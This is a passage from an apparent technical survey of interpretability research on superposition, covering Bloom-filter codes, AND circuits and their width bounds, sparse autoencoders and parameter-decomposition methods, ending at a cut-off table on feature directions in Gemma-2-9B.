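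Gibson acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete. The main gap is that it doesn't fully explain why the network gives the correct tokens nearly equal probabilities. Because the weights vary in size, two fully covered codewords can produce different logits. Training could compensate by making the weights in each codeword add up to about the same total, after allowing for the typical value at each position. Gibson calculated this total for every token and found that the totals were similar, but not similar enough to produce probabilities this close. A difference of half a logit, for example, would make one token 1.65 times as probable as another.

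The calculation omits contributions from neurons outside the codeword, which may correct some of the differences. It is still accurate enough to explain why false positives are rare, because a single missing position lowers the logit by more than the totals vary. Gibson was satisfied that the network implements a Bloom filter but left open whether anyone could prove it.

All of this evidence comes from observing the network. Changing the network's weights would test the account more directly. For example, a researcher could take a near-miss token, move its one uncovered position to a neuron inside the union, and check whether the token then received a full share of the probability.

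### How error falls with width

Gibson argues that this probabilistic method needs much less width for a given error than the usual picture of superposition, in which features have random, nearly perpendicular directions. The standard analysis of Bloom filters shows why. At the best codeword length, an absent token is a false positive with probability of about exp(−(ln 2)²·m/k). Multiplying by n and setting the result equal to an acceptable failure rate δ gives

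m ≈ 2.1·k·ln(n/δ)

For k = 5 and n = 1,000, limiting failures to one input in 100 takes about 120 positions, and limiting them to one in 10,000 takes about 168. If the output weights are large enough to suppress near misses, the output is almost exactly right whenever there is no false positive, so the average squared error falls in proportion to the failure rate. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore takes only about 48 more positions.

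With random directions and a linear readout at full gain, the average squared error falls only as 1/m, so cutting it 100-fold takes 100 times the width. The difference arises because the linear readout has a small error on every input, but the Bloom filter has almost no error on most inputs and a large one on a few.

If the random directions also get a threshold, however, about 490 dimensions are enough by Vompa's bound to identify five on/off features among 1,000 with a failure rate of one in 100. That is about four times the width of the Bloom filter, but both widths grow with the same logarithm. The slow growth comes from thresholding and accepting rare failures, so it doesn't require binary codewords. The advantage of binary codewords in this task is that a simple hidden layer can remove the varying amplitudes.

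Gibson derived the scaling from the hand construction but did not report how the error changes across trained networks of different widths. If training finds equally good codewords at every size, the logarithm of the failure rate should fall roughly linearly with width. If the learned codewords follow the best length for a Bloom filter, their length should also grow in proportion to m/k. Gibson lists the relation between the learned and theoretical densities as an open question.

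## Comparing learned circuits with hand-built ones

Gibson's Bloom filter began as a set of weights chosen by hand. Such a construction proves that a network of a given size can do a task, but not that training will find the same weights, since many others may work equally well. A lower bound applies to every network, whether its weights were set by hand or learned by gradient descent. The best-studied comparison involves computing the logical AND of pairs of features, where trained networks have not always matched the theorists' designs.

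### Every AND from random sparse codes

For features that are either on (1) or off (0), the AND of x₁ and x₂ is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it exactly, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A network with one neuron for every pair of n features needs n(n−1)/2 neurons, or 4,950 for n = 100.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer neurons are enough if at most k features are on at once. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it stays off until at least two features in its subset are on. The decoder reads the AND of a pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

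Suppose there are 100 features and 1,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with probability ρ = 0.1. Then about ten neurons read both features of any given pair, and each neuron reads both features of about 50 pairs. If only the two features of a pair are on, all ten of its neurons output 1. If a third feature is also on, typically one of the ten reads it and outputs 2, which raises the average to 1.1. If only one feature of the pair is on, along with two others, the average is about 0.2 instead of 0.

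A smaller ρ reduces these errors but leaves fewer neurons to average over. Hänni and colleagues set ρ to log²n/√m, which leaves about log⁴n neurons per pair. For a fixed k and a maximum error of ε, the required width grows only as log⁸n/ε², while the number of pairs grows as n². But the width is smaller than the number of pairs only at very large n. With natural logarithms and no constant factors, log⁸n is 52 million at n = 10,000, slightly more than the number of pairs.

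This calculation assumes that each feature has its own input. If the inputs are in superposition in m dimensions, every neuron adds up the interference from all the features in its subset, and the variance of that sum is about ρnk/m. With ρ close to 1/√m, this variance stays small only if m is larger than about n^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million features. Hänni and colleagues give the same width for this case, ignoring logarithmic factors.

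### Correcting errors between layers

A larger logical circuit feeds the results of one layer of ANDs into the next, and small errors can then grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing an error-correction layer between successive AND layers. On/off features make correction possible, because a reading of 0.1 or 0.9 can only be a distorted 0 or 1. For a single feature, two ReLUs are enough:

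f(z) = ReLU(2z − 0.5) − ReLU(2z − 1.5)

This function outputs exactly 0 for any reading below 0.25 and exactly 1 for any reading above 0.75. With more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own pair of ReLUs, so the correction must also happen in superposition. Hänni and colleagues prove that one layer can do this for up to about m^1.5 features if the interference is already small, of order 1/√m.

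A network of width about n^(2/3)·k² that alternates the two types of layer can compute any circuit with n on/off values per step, as long as at most k are on at any step. It needs two layers per step and fails on a negligible fraction of inputs. The number of steps can be as large as any fixed power of n. The proof does not extend to continuous amplitudes, where a reading of 0.9 may be the correct value rather than a noisy 1.

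### A limit from counting

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute N ANDs. It considers an architecture that must be able to compute any list of N ANDs by changing only its weights. The weights must therefore contain enough information to distinguish all possible lists, which takes on the order of N·log N bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and each layer of m neurons has m² weights, m must be at least of order √(N·log N). The argument makes no assumption about the activation function or the codes, and it still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed minority of inputs.

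The same argument applies to a network that only has to rearrange its features. There are 1,000! ways to order 1,000 features, so specifying one takes about 8,530 bits. With 8-bit weights, a single square layer needs at least 33 neurons to do this, or about 1,520 for a million features.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit. It computes N ANDs without error in a fixed number of layers, with a width of order √N·log N, if only a fixed number of inputs are on at once. Its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs that are on.

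The all-pairs construction of Hänni and colleagues does not break this limit, although it computes about n²/2 ANDs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log n. Computing every pair is a single fixed task, and the decoder selects particular ANDs using separate weights for each output.

### Trained networks that use a code for each AND

Hänni and colleagues give each input a code. For inputs that take part in only a few ANDs, Adler and Shavit instead assign a random set of neurons to each AND and connect both of its inputs to that set. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found that trained networks learn similar codes.

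One of their networks had 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the network had to report whether both inputs of any pair were on. Inputs 3 and 11 formed a pair, and both had positive weights to six neurons with positive output weights (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15). Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different pairs and shared only two such neurons, 0 and 4, so together they produced a much weaker signal. They also both drove neuron 3, whose negative output weight offset that signal. Inputs 3 and 11 had weights of opposite sign to neuron 3, so their effects on it largely cancelled.

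With enough training data, Adler and colleagues could almost always reconstruct the whole list of pairs from the first-layer weights. But this network had two neurons for every AND, so the ANDs didn't need to share neurons. In harder tests with ANDs of four features, training errors appeared once the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden neurons. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the form of the code than for the large savings in neurons that the theory allows.

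### A dense circuit for the same task

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the all-pairs task itself. The input had 100 on/off features, exactly three of them on at a time, and the network had 1,000 ReLU neurons. A linear decoder produced an output for every pair. Because most pairs have neither feature on, Newgas reweighted the squared error so that the groups of pairs with two, one and no active features counted equally.

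Training produced a dense network, unlike the sparse hand-built construction. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, apparently at random, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron therefore took input from every feature, and the decoder used every neuron for every output.

For any two features x₁ and x₂, the neurons fall into four groups according to their weights for those features. Group A has weight 0.1 for both, and group C has −0.25 for both. Group B₁ has 0.1 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂, and group B₂ has the reverse. The table shows each group's output when no other feature is on, with a bias of 0.05.

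| Group | Neither on | Only x₁ on | Only x₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined: 4(A − B₁ − B₂ + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If only one feature is on, group A and one of the B groups have the same output, so the subtraction cancels them. If both are on, the negative weight switches off both B groups, leaving only group A. The decoder averages over each group and combines the averages as in the last row.

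The same neurons can compute other functions with a different decoder. For example, (20B₁ + 20B₂ − 40C)/3 equals 1 when exactly one of the two features is on.

### Why the dense circuit can do better

Other active features disturb both circuits. The next table gives estimated readings for one pair at the sizes Newgas used, using ρ = 0.1 for the sparse circuit and the typical weights above for the dense one. The ± values are standard deviations over the random choice of weights.

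| Features on | Correct output | Sparse circuit | Dense circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, plus one other | 1 | 1.10 ± 0.09 | 1.05 ± 0.03 |
| One, plus two others | 0 | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.06 |
| Neither, and three others | 0 | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.12 |

The sparse circuit averages over only about ten neurons, and other active features can only raise its readings. The dense circuit averages over all 1,000, and the false signals mostly cancel between groups. It does worse when neither feature is on, because group C has only about 60 neurons, so its average is noisy. With the three cases weighted equally, the dense circuit's typical error is half the sparse circuit's. Subtracting a constant from the sparse readings would reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

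Newgas estimates, using unproven approximations, that the variance of a reading is of order k²/m for the dense circuit and k/(√m·log²n) for the sparse one. The dense circuit therefore has lower variance as long as k grows more slowly than √m/log²n. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sparse circuit, because Hänni and colleagues chose its density to make a proof possible rather than to minimize the average error.

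Weight decay also favours the dense circuit, since it penalizes a few large weights more than many small ones. Even networks with enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron kept the dense circuit. The dense circuit became less common when more features were active. With ten or more active features, some networks output about 0.4(x₁ + x₂), and in others the first layer stayed close to its random starting weights, especially when they had no more neurons than features.

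Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear decoder can read the AND of every pair of features from a wide enough untrained layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only one feature of a pair is on, neurons output 0.40 on average, whether their weights for the two features have matching or opposite signs. When both features are on, the average is 0.80 for neurons with matching signs and 0.33 for those with opposite signs. The decoder can therefore get the AND by subtracting the opposite-sign average from the matching-sign average.

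Newgas froze a random first layer and trained only the decoder. The decoder learned a similar pattern of weights, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Successfully reading out a function is therefore weak evidence that training put it there. Shi and colleagues add that a successful readout also does not show that later layers use the function.

### Recognising names with two neurons

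Training can also find a method that a task's designers did not expect. In one memorisation task, the network receives a first name and a last name and must report whether they form one of eight valid pairs. A hand-built solution gives each pair a three-bit number and uses two neurons for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and fires only if both names have its value for that bit. A valid pair activates three neurons and an invalid pair at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. This solution needs 2·log₂N neurons for N pairs, or 12 for 64 pairs.

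When researchers trained a network with six neurons, a couple of them learned to recognise valid pairs in roughly this way. Others worked in twos to detect invalid pairs by subtraction. Each first name had a score, and the matching last name had the opposite score. If s is the sum of the two scores, the two neurons compute

ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|

Suppose three first names have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and their matching last names have scores of −1, −2 and −3. The first name with score 2 and its own last name add up to 0. If that first name is combined with the last name with score −1, the sum is 1, and the network rejects the combination. These two neurons can handle any number of pairs, provided that no name belongs to more than one pair. The researchers also trained networks with only two neurons, which learned this method reliably only with a favourable starting point or extra help during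 training.

The subtractive method saves neurons by using more precise weights. N pairs need N different scores, so each weight needs about log₂N bits. Adler and Shavit's limit on neurons instead assumes a fixed number of bits per weight. The method also discards the identity of the pair, so a later layer could not use |s| to retrieve facts about the person, though it could use the three-bit code.

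### Noise that returns in the next layer

Networks with a single hidden layer avoid the largest source of error in deeper ones. Suppose a network with m neurons per layer has to run T small circuits, each d neurons wide, where Td is larger than m and only k circuits are active on any input. To limit interference, the network copies each small-circuit neuron onto several of its own neurons, and any two circuits share as few neurons as possible.

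In the first layer, active circuits leak some signal into inactive ones through the neurons they share. The typical error is about √(kd/m), which does not depend on T. In the second layer, the inactive circuits' weights act on this leaked signal and send the results to neurons that active circuits use. Each inactive circuit returns only a little noise, but there are many of them, so the resulting error in the active circuits is about √(kTd²/m²). This error accumulates over the following layers.

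ReLUs limit the noise by keeping neurons at zero unless an active circuit uses them. Without this suppression, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/m) per layer, which is above 1 whenever the circuits are in superposition. Even with suppression, the network can hold at most about m²/(k²d²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit, like Adler and Shavit's, grows with the square of the width.

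A test with hand-coded weights showed how restrictive this is in practice. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of width 4, or 2.2 circuit neurons for each real one. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer if its on-switch was set. For the first four of five rotations, the average error with one active circuit stayed below the error from always guessing the mean. With more active circuits, this held for only the first three. In the worst cases with three active circuits, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. Errors grew faster than the theory predicted because large errors switched on idle neurons, which let more noise through.

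These results may explain why Newgas found a dense circuit. The circuit's inputs were clean and no further layer of neurons followed, so noise in unused circuits did no harm. In a deeper network, any connection that carries a signal also carries noise, which favours circuits that use few neurons. In preliminary experiments with one-layer networks, circuits connected sparsely to the neurons when noise was added to the inputs, but not when the inputs were clean. Sparse connections can also have other causes, since the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim learned its short codewords from clean inputs.

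### Removing the noise instead of correcting it

If exactly one circuit is active at a time, a different construction has no error. It divides the m neurons into m/d blocks of d neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks. The circuit's data moves back and forth between its two blocks, one step per layer. At every layer, extra neurons that identify the active circuit apply a large negative bias to all blocks except the destination, so only that block can be active. The weights from one block to the other can then implement that circuit's next step.

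Dividing 1,024 neurons into blocks of eight gives 128 blocks and 128², or 16,384, circuits. The identifying neurons bring the total width to 1,159 in the most compact version. A test of a slightly wider version with 16,384 random circuits covered only one layer, but more layers can follow because the output has the same format as the input. The network needs two more layers than the small circuits do, to load and unload the data.

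The construction does not work when several circuits are active at once. If one circuit sends data from block 1 to block 3 while another sends data from block 2 to block 4, blocks 3 and 4 must both stay open. The weights from block 1 to block 4, which belong to a third circuit, then mix the first circuit's data into the second's. The input must also specify which circuit to run. A network that must infer this from noisy features still needs some form of denoising.

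### How wide must the shared vector be?

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated precise limits for reading ANDs from features in superposition. They store n on/off features, k of them on, along random directions in m dimensions. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, so only the stored vector is in superposition. The unit adds the readings of its two features. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so a natural threshold is 3/2.

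The required width depends on what counts as success. The table gives this width as a multiple of k·ln n, assuming features are so sparse that ln k is negligible compared with ln n.

| Threshold | Expected number of errors approaches zero | All outputs are probably correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 16 | 8 |
| Best choice | 4 | 2 |

Different units use the same readings, so their errors tend to occur together. If an inactive feature has an unusually high reading, its pairs with many active features may all fail at once. A few inputs with enormous numbers of errors can dominate the average error count. In an extreme simulation with 1,024 active features, all 4,096 sampled inputs gave perfect outputs, although the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹. Pairs with only one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, so false positives are the main danger, and raising the threshold above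 3/2 helps.

Denoising the features before combining them can also require less width. When n = k⁴, recovering every feature takes a width of about 18k·ln k, after which exact ANDs add no further error. Reading the ANDs directly takes about 50k·ln k, even with the best threshold, because each sum contains the interference from two readings. The advantage is greatest when k is large relative to n and disappears at extreme sparsity.

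These widths apply to random sets of active features. If the network must be correct for every possible set, the width grows as k² instead of k, as in the worst-case bounds of Garg and colleagues. A layer that stores the results must also hold more active values, because ten active features produce 45 active ANDs. Li and colleagues give a sufficient width for circuits with several layers but do not show that it is necessary. It is still unknown whether learned directions, which may be correlated, follow the same limits.

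## Testing interpretability tools on solved networks

Researchers who study language models rely on tools that search for features and mechanisms automatically. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can test these tools on a small network whose algorithm is known. They run the tool without using the known solution, then compare its output with that solution. Some tools can be tested with just artificial activations, which are made by adding up known directions with known amplitudes.

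Different tools have to recover different things, and each common measure has a blind spot:

| What the tool should recover | Common measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | Mean max cosine similarity | Superfluous directions, wrong lengths |
| Which features are active | Precision and recall | Wrong amplitudes |
| Amplitudes | Mean correlation coefficient | Estimates that are all too small by the same factor |
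| Mechanism | Effect of removing a part of the network | Effects of combinations nobody tried |

Mean max cosine similarity takes each true direction, finds the learned direction with the largest cosine to it, and averages these cosines. A score of 1 means that every true direction has an exact match. But a high score is easy to get in very few dimensions. With 20 evenly spaced learned directions in a plane, every possible direction lies within 9 degrees of one of them, so the score is at least 0.987 whatever the true features are.

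### Sparse autoencoders on artificial activations

A sparse autoencoder receives a layer's state h, a list of m numbers, and computes more than m estimates z:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = Dz

The columns of D are the learned feature directions, which form the dictionary. Training minimizes the reconstruction error |h − ĥ|² plus λ times the sum of the estimates. This second term, the L1 penalty, keeps most of the estimates at zero. The encoder here maps neurons to feature estimates, as the decoder did in the toy autoencoder. It has only one threshold per feature, and its directions have to be discovered in training.

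In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the true feature directions. They generated activations from twice as many features as dimensions, made some features more common than others, and added correlations between them. The autoencoder found nearly all the directions, although its loss did not directly reward this. It worked best with a sparsity penalty between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a much weaker penalty, it reconstructed the activations well but learned the wrong directions, so low reconstruction error is poor evidence that the features are right.

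The dictionary could have up to eight times as many directions as there were true features, although larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties. The group also used the known features to look for signs of good settings that would be visible even when the features were unknown. For example, dead units, which never activate, appeared when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. The largest settings without dead units were within the best range.

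### Why the L1 penalty makes amplitudes too small

Suppose that one feature is active at amplitude a, and the dictionary contains its exact direction with length one. If the reconstruction error has weight ½, the loss for an estimate z is

½(a − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = a − λ, or at zero if a is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1, an amplitude of 1 becomes 0.9, 0.3 becomes 0.2, and 0.05 becomes 0. A better optimizer cannot correct these underestimates, because they minimize the loss.

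TopK autoencoders avoid the penalty by keeping a fixed number of the largest estimates. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, point out two drawbacks: inputs may differ in how many features they contain, and the learned features depend heavily on the random starting weights.

### One pass or many

The encoder computes all its estimates in one pass. Classical sparse coding instead solves a separate minimization problem for every input. One method, ISTA, starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

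z ← S(z + ηDᵀ(h − Dz))

where η is the step size and S subtracts ηλ from each entry and sets negative results to zero. The difference h − Dz is the part of the activation that the current estimates do not yet explain, so the repeated updates remove interference, as in orthogonal matching pursuit. FISTA is a faster version of the same method.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows what this gains. A decoder with one ReLU per feature could prevent false readings only by making weak features less accurate. Iterative inference with λ = 0.05 also gives no false readings when one feature is active, but it loses much less:

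| True amplitude | One ReLU per feature | Iterative inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |

Iterative inference can still identify the wrong features. If two features that are not neighbours in the pentagon are both active at amplitude 1, they produce the same hidden state as the feature between them active alone at amplitude 0.62. The method returns the single feature because it is the sparser explanation.

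The amortization gap is the difference in quality between one-pass estimates and the best sparse estimates. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for every activation. A single linear map followed by a threshold usually can't do this.

### Unfamiliar combinations of features

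In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this gap explains why sparse autoencoders do badly on feature combinations missing from their training data. They used a random matrix to mix n features, with amplitudes between 0 and 1, into m dimensions. Feature 1 was active only alongside features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only alongside features from the second half in the test data.

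FISTA with the true dictionary handled the new combinations almost perfectly. A simple classifier using its estimates predicted whether feature 1 was above 0.5 with about 97% accuracy for every n from 50 to 10,000. The activations therefore contained enough information, so the failure had to come from the autoencoder's inference, its dictionary or both.

To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This brought modest gains at most, and the correlation with the true amplitudes stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most types of autoencoder. They also learned a dictionary with the classical method, which alternates between estimating amplitudes with FISTA and adjusting the directions. Where that method succeeded, the correlation was between about 0.75 and 0.95. The main problem was therefore that the autoencoders'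 dictionary columns had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, which no inference method can correct.

More training data did not help the autoencoders. In an experiment with 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, the classical method's correlation rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000, while the ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off between about 0.35 and 0.45.

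The classical method also failed when there were many features. With n = 10,000, its correlation fell to about 0.3 on both familiar and unfamiliar combinations. Scarce data may explain part of this failure, because the experiments that varied n used only 5,000 training examples, each with ten active features. With n = 5,000 features, each feature appeared in about ten examples.

The gap between these autoencoders and Conjecture's much better ones is harder to explain, because both groups had about two features per dimension. One possible reason is that the sparsity penalty was too weak. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained their autoencoders with a penalty of 0.0001, and the ReLU version sometimes activated about 90% of all features, which is far from sparse. Penalties from different experiments are not directly comparable, but Conjecture saw a similar failure when its penalty was too weak.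 Barin-Pacela and colleagues did vary the penalty that FISTA used, but that cannot change a dictionary that has already been trained.

In some tests with 100 features, the TopK autoencoder, which needs no penalty, learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. But with 5,000 features, only 3% of the features it switched on were truly active.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues also suggest that units which fire too often learn poorly. They trained autoencoders on artificial data while controlling how often each unit fired. A unit learned a feature reliably only if its firing rate q was close enough to the feature's probability p. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their theory gives the range

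p ≲ q ≲ min(√p, mp)

For p = 0.1, the upper limit is at most about 0.3, far below a firing rate of 0.9. They turned this into a training method that lowers a unit's bias when it fires too often and raises it when it fires too rarely. Groups of units have different target rates, so that some suit common features and others rare ones. They proved that a method of this kind recovers every feature if the data follow their statistical model.

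The encoder swap shows that better inference cannot make up for a bad dictionary. In the pentagon, though, one-pass inference is not good enough even with the right dictionary.

### When the answer key is in doubt

A tool can also fail because the data do not single out the features the experimenter intended. In one experiment, researchers trained the toy autoencoder on two pairs of features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had exactly one colour and one shape. With two hidden dimensions, the network placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other.

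The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden values. Most of the learned directions lay at 45 degrees to the axes, so each represented a combination, such as a red square, instead of a single colour or shape. Changing the learning rate and the penalty did not reliably prevent this.

Critics replied that the autoencoders might have found the right features. In the first version of the experiment, the colour and the shape always had the same amplitude, so every hidden state lay on one of the diagonals. This made combinations of colour and shape the more natural features, and one of the researchers accepted the objection.

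In the second version, the two amplitudes varied independently, and the hidden states filled a square. The autoencoders found the combinations even more consistently, because the L1 penalty is 6% lower along the diagonals than along the original directions. For a state with coordinates x and y, the original directions need a total amplitude of |x| + |y|, which averages 1. The diagonals need √2 times the larger of |x| and |y|, which averages 0.94. Neither description is sparser, since both use two directions on almost every input.

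The colour and shape amplitudes are independent, unlike the diagonal coordinates. A method that looked for independent coordinates could use this difference to help identify the original features, but the L1 penalty does not use it. If more than about 22% of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape, the original directions would have the lower penalty.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

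Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations but not how its weights compute with them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into components, each of which should carry out one mechanism. Braun and colleagues require that the components add up to the original weights, that the network need only a few of them on any one input, and that each be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers.

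Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) starts with many components, each as large as the whole network. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and keeps only the k most influential ones. Training then adjusts the components so that these k reproduce the original network's output. Further loss terms make all the components add up to the original weights and penalize components with high rank.

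Braun and colleagues used the columns of W as the ground truth for decomposing the toy autoencoder ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Component i should contain the direction wᵢ in column i and zeros elsewhere. If only feature i is active, setting the other columns to zero hardly changes the output, because the ReLU already removes most of their interference. Standard matrix factorizations such as singular value decomposition cannot find these n components because they give at most m.

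APD found the right directions, but the components were 6 to 11% too short. Since the components still summed to W, the missing parts must have ended up in other components. The group at Apollo Research (2025) acknowledged that the results took a lot of tuning and that some components still mixed mechanisms. It suspected that the fixed number k was the cause.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) replaces both the gradients and the choice of k. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains small networks to predict each piece's importance g, from 0 to 1, on a given input. It multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and trains the resulting network to match the original output. A piece with g = 0 may therefore be kept, removed or weakened by any amount, in any combination with other unimportant pieces. A penalty on g pushes it toward 0 for as many pieces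 as possible.

| Toy autoencoder | Method | Mean max cosine similarity | Length relative to the true column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.01 |

SPD had 20 pieces available for the model with five features, so the cosine alone would be weak evidence. The lengths are more convincing, because an extra piece that happened to point in the right direction would be much too short.

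A second test inserted an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ. This matrix leaves its input unchanged and acts the same way on every feature, so a good method should not split it into one part per feature. APD failed on this model, but SPD found five pieces for W and two for the identity matrix, which is the fewest rank-one pieces that can add up to it.

Random removals can still miss a rare combination that would change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a successor to SPD that searches for harmful removals.

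The toy autoencoder is also an easy test in that its features overlap but its mechanisms do not, because each entry of W belongs to exactly one column. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points this out and proposes a harder version in which each output must be a weighted sum of all the features, so the mechanisms have to share weights.

### Two answers for the same matrix

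The compressed-computation network was meant to be that harder test, but Bhagat and colleagues traced its low loss to an unintended term in the target. APD and SPD both split its input weights into 100 components, one for each feature. In the output weights, APD found roughly one component per feature, while SPD found 50 pieces that mostly acted together as one large component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's result to a poor choice of k. There is no agreed correct decomposition of the output weights, so this network can't be used to determine which method is right.

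In an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a critic argued that even the 100 input components show little. Because the network's 100 embedding directions are linearly independent, any matrix that reads from them, trained or not, can be split exactly into 100 rank-one parts, one per feature. Bushnaq, an author of both methods, replied that one should expect a single component for the output weights, because reading each result back separately would add a lot of noise. But he agreed that the network was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped".

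In July 2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* used the same network to test a version of parameter decomposition that looks only for mechanisms used on chosen inputs. Given three of the 100 features, the method found exactly three components for the input weights, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

### The binary-code network as a test

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offered their binary-code network as a replacement and planned to test decomposition methods on it. As of December 2026, no APD or SPD results on this network appear to have been published. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* measured how well linear readouts work on the network but did not decompose its weights.

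Given the known algorithm, a successful decomposition of the encoder should find 100 components, each with large positive weights to the 5 to 7 neurons of one codeword. In the simple version of the network, these components are the columns of the encoder matrix, so the test would again be easy. The version with a random 1,000-dimensional embedding learns the same code, but those columns don't appear directly in its weights.

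The decoder is less clear-cut, because it could be treated as one component or split into 50, one for each neuron. It approximately inverts the whole encoder, which suggests a single component. But when a single positive feature is active, all the neurons outside its codeword are off, so removing their output weights changes nothing. The 50-part split would therefore meet the requirements of faithfulness and simplicity, and a lone positive feature would need only 5 to 7 of the parts. Anyone grading a tool on this network would have to decide in advance which answer counts as correct.

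## Looking for the same mechanisms in language models

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they test for a toy network's mechanism by predicting what effects it would have in a larger network and looking for them. Since 2025, they have done this for error correction, interference between features and Bloom filters.

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through many layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running sum, called the residual stream, carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each token's vector separately.

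### Pushing activations off course

The deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues need layers that remove interference but keep the features. A network with such layers should respond less to a small push in an arbitrary direction than to an equal push along a feature's direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction on six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

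Their main experiments used Google's Gemma-2-9B. They took the residual-stream vector of the last token in a five-token text at layer 2 and rotated it by an angle α toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer had moved. Each result is the median over 30 texts.

Small rotations have almost no effect at the later layer, and the response grows only at larger angles. Earlier work called these flat regions activation plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim recorded the angle at which the response crossed a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

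Some directions break the plateau sooner than others, but this alone does not show that the model treats them as features. The sharper test is whether a mixture of two directions has less effect than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim modelled the response to a push v as

R(v) = F(Σ cᵢ|wᵢ·v|ʳ)

where wᵢ is a direction of length one, cᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it, and F is some function of the sum. For two perpendicular directions, let x and y be the components of the push at the edge of the plateau, each divided by the push needed along that direction alone. The edge is then the curve xʳ + yʳ = 1. It is a circle for r = 2 and bulges toward a square as r increases.

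If the two directions are equally sensitive, a push along an equal mixture of them must be 2^(1/2 − 1/r) times as large as a push along one of them. The two pushes are the same size at r = 2, and the mixed push is 5% larger at r = 2.3, 12% larger at r = 3, and 41% larger in the limit of very large r.

When the exponent is 2, the sum is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, with at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so at most m feature directions can produce a larger response than all their mixtures. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

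### Candidate features and controls

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used three kinds of candidate features. The first kind, contrastive directions, are average differences between the activations of matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, with 14 for properties such as gender, wealth and verb tense, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. They also used the 33 most active directions from a sparse autoencoder, and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for pushes with the largest effect on later layers.

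The controls were random directions, principal components of the activations, and average differences between randomly paired texts. The random pairs are the strictest control because they go through the same averaging as the contrastive directions but share no concept.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
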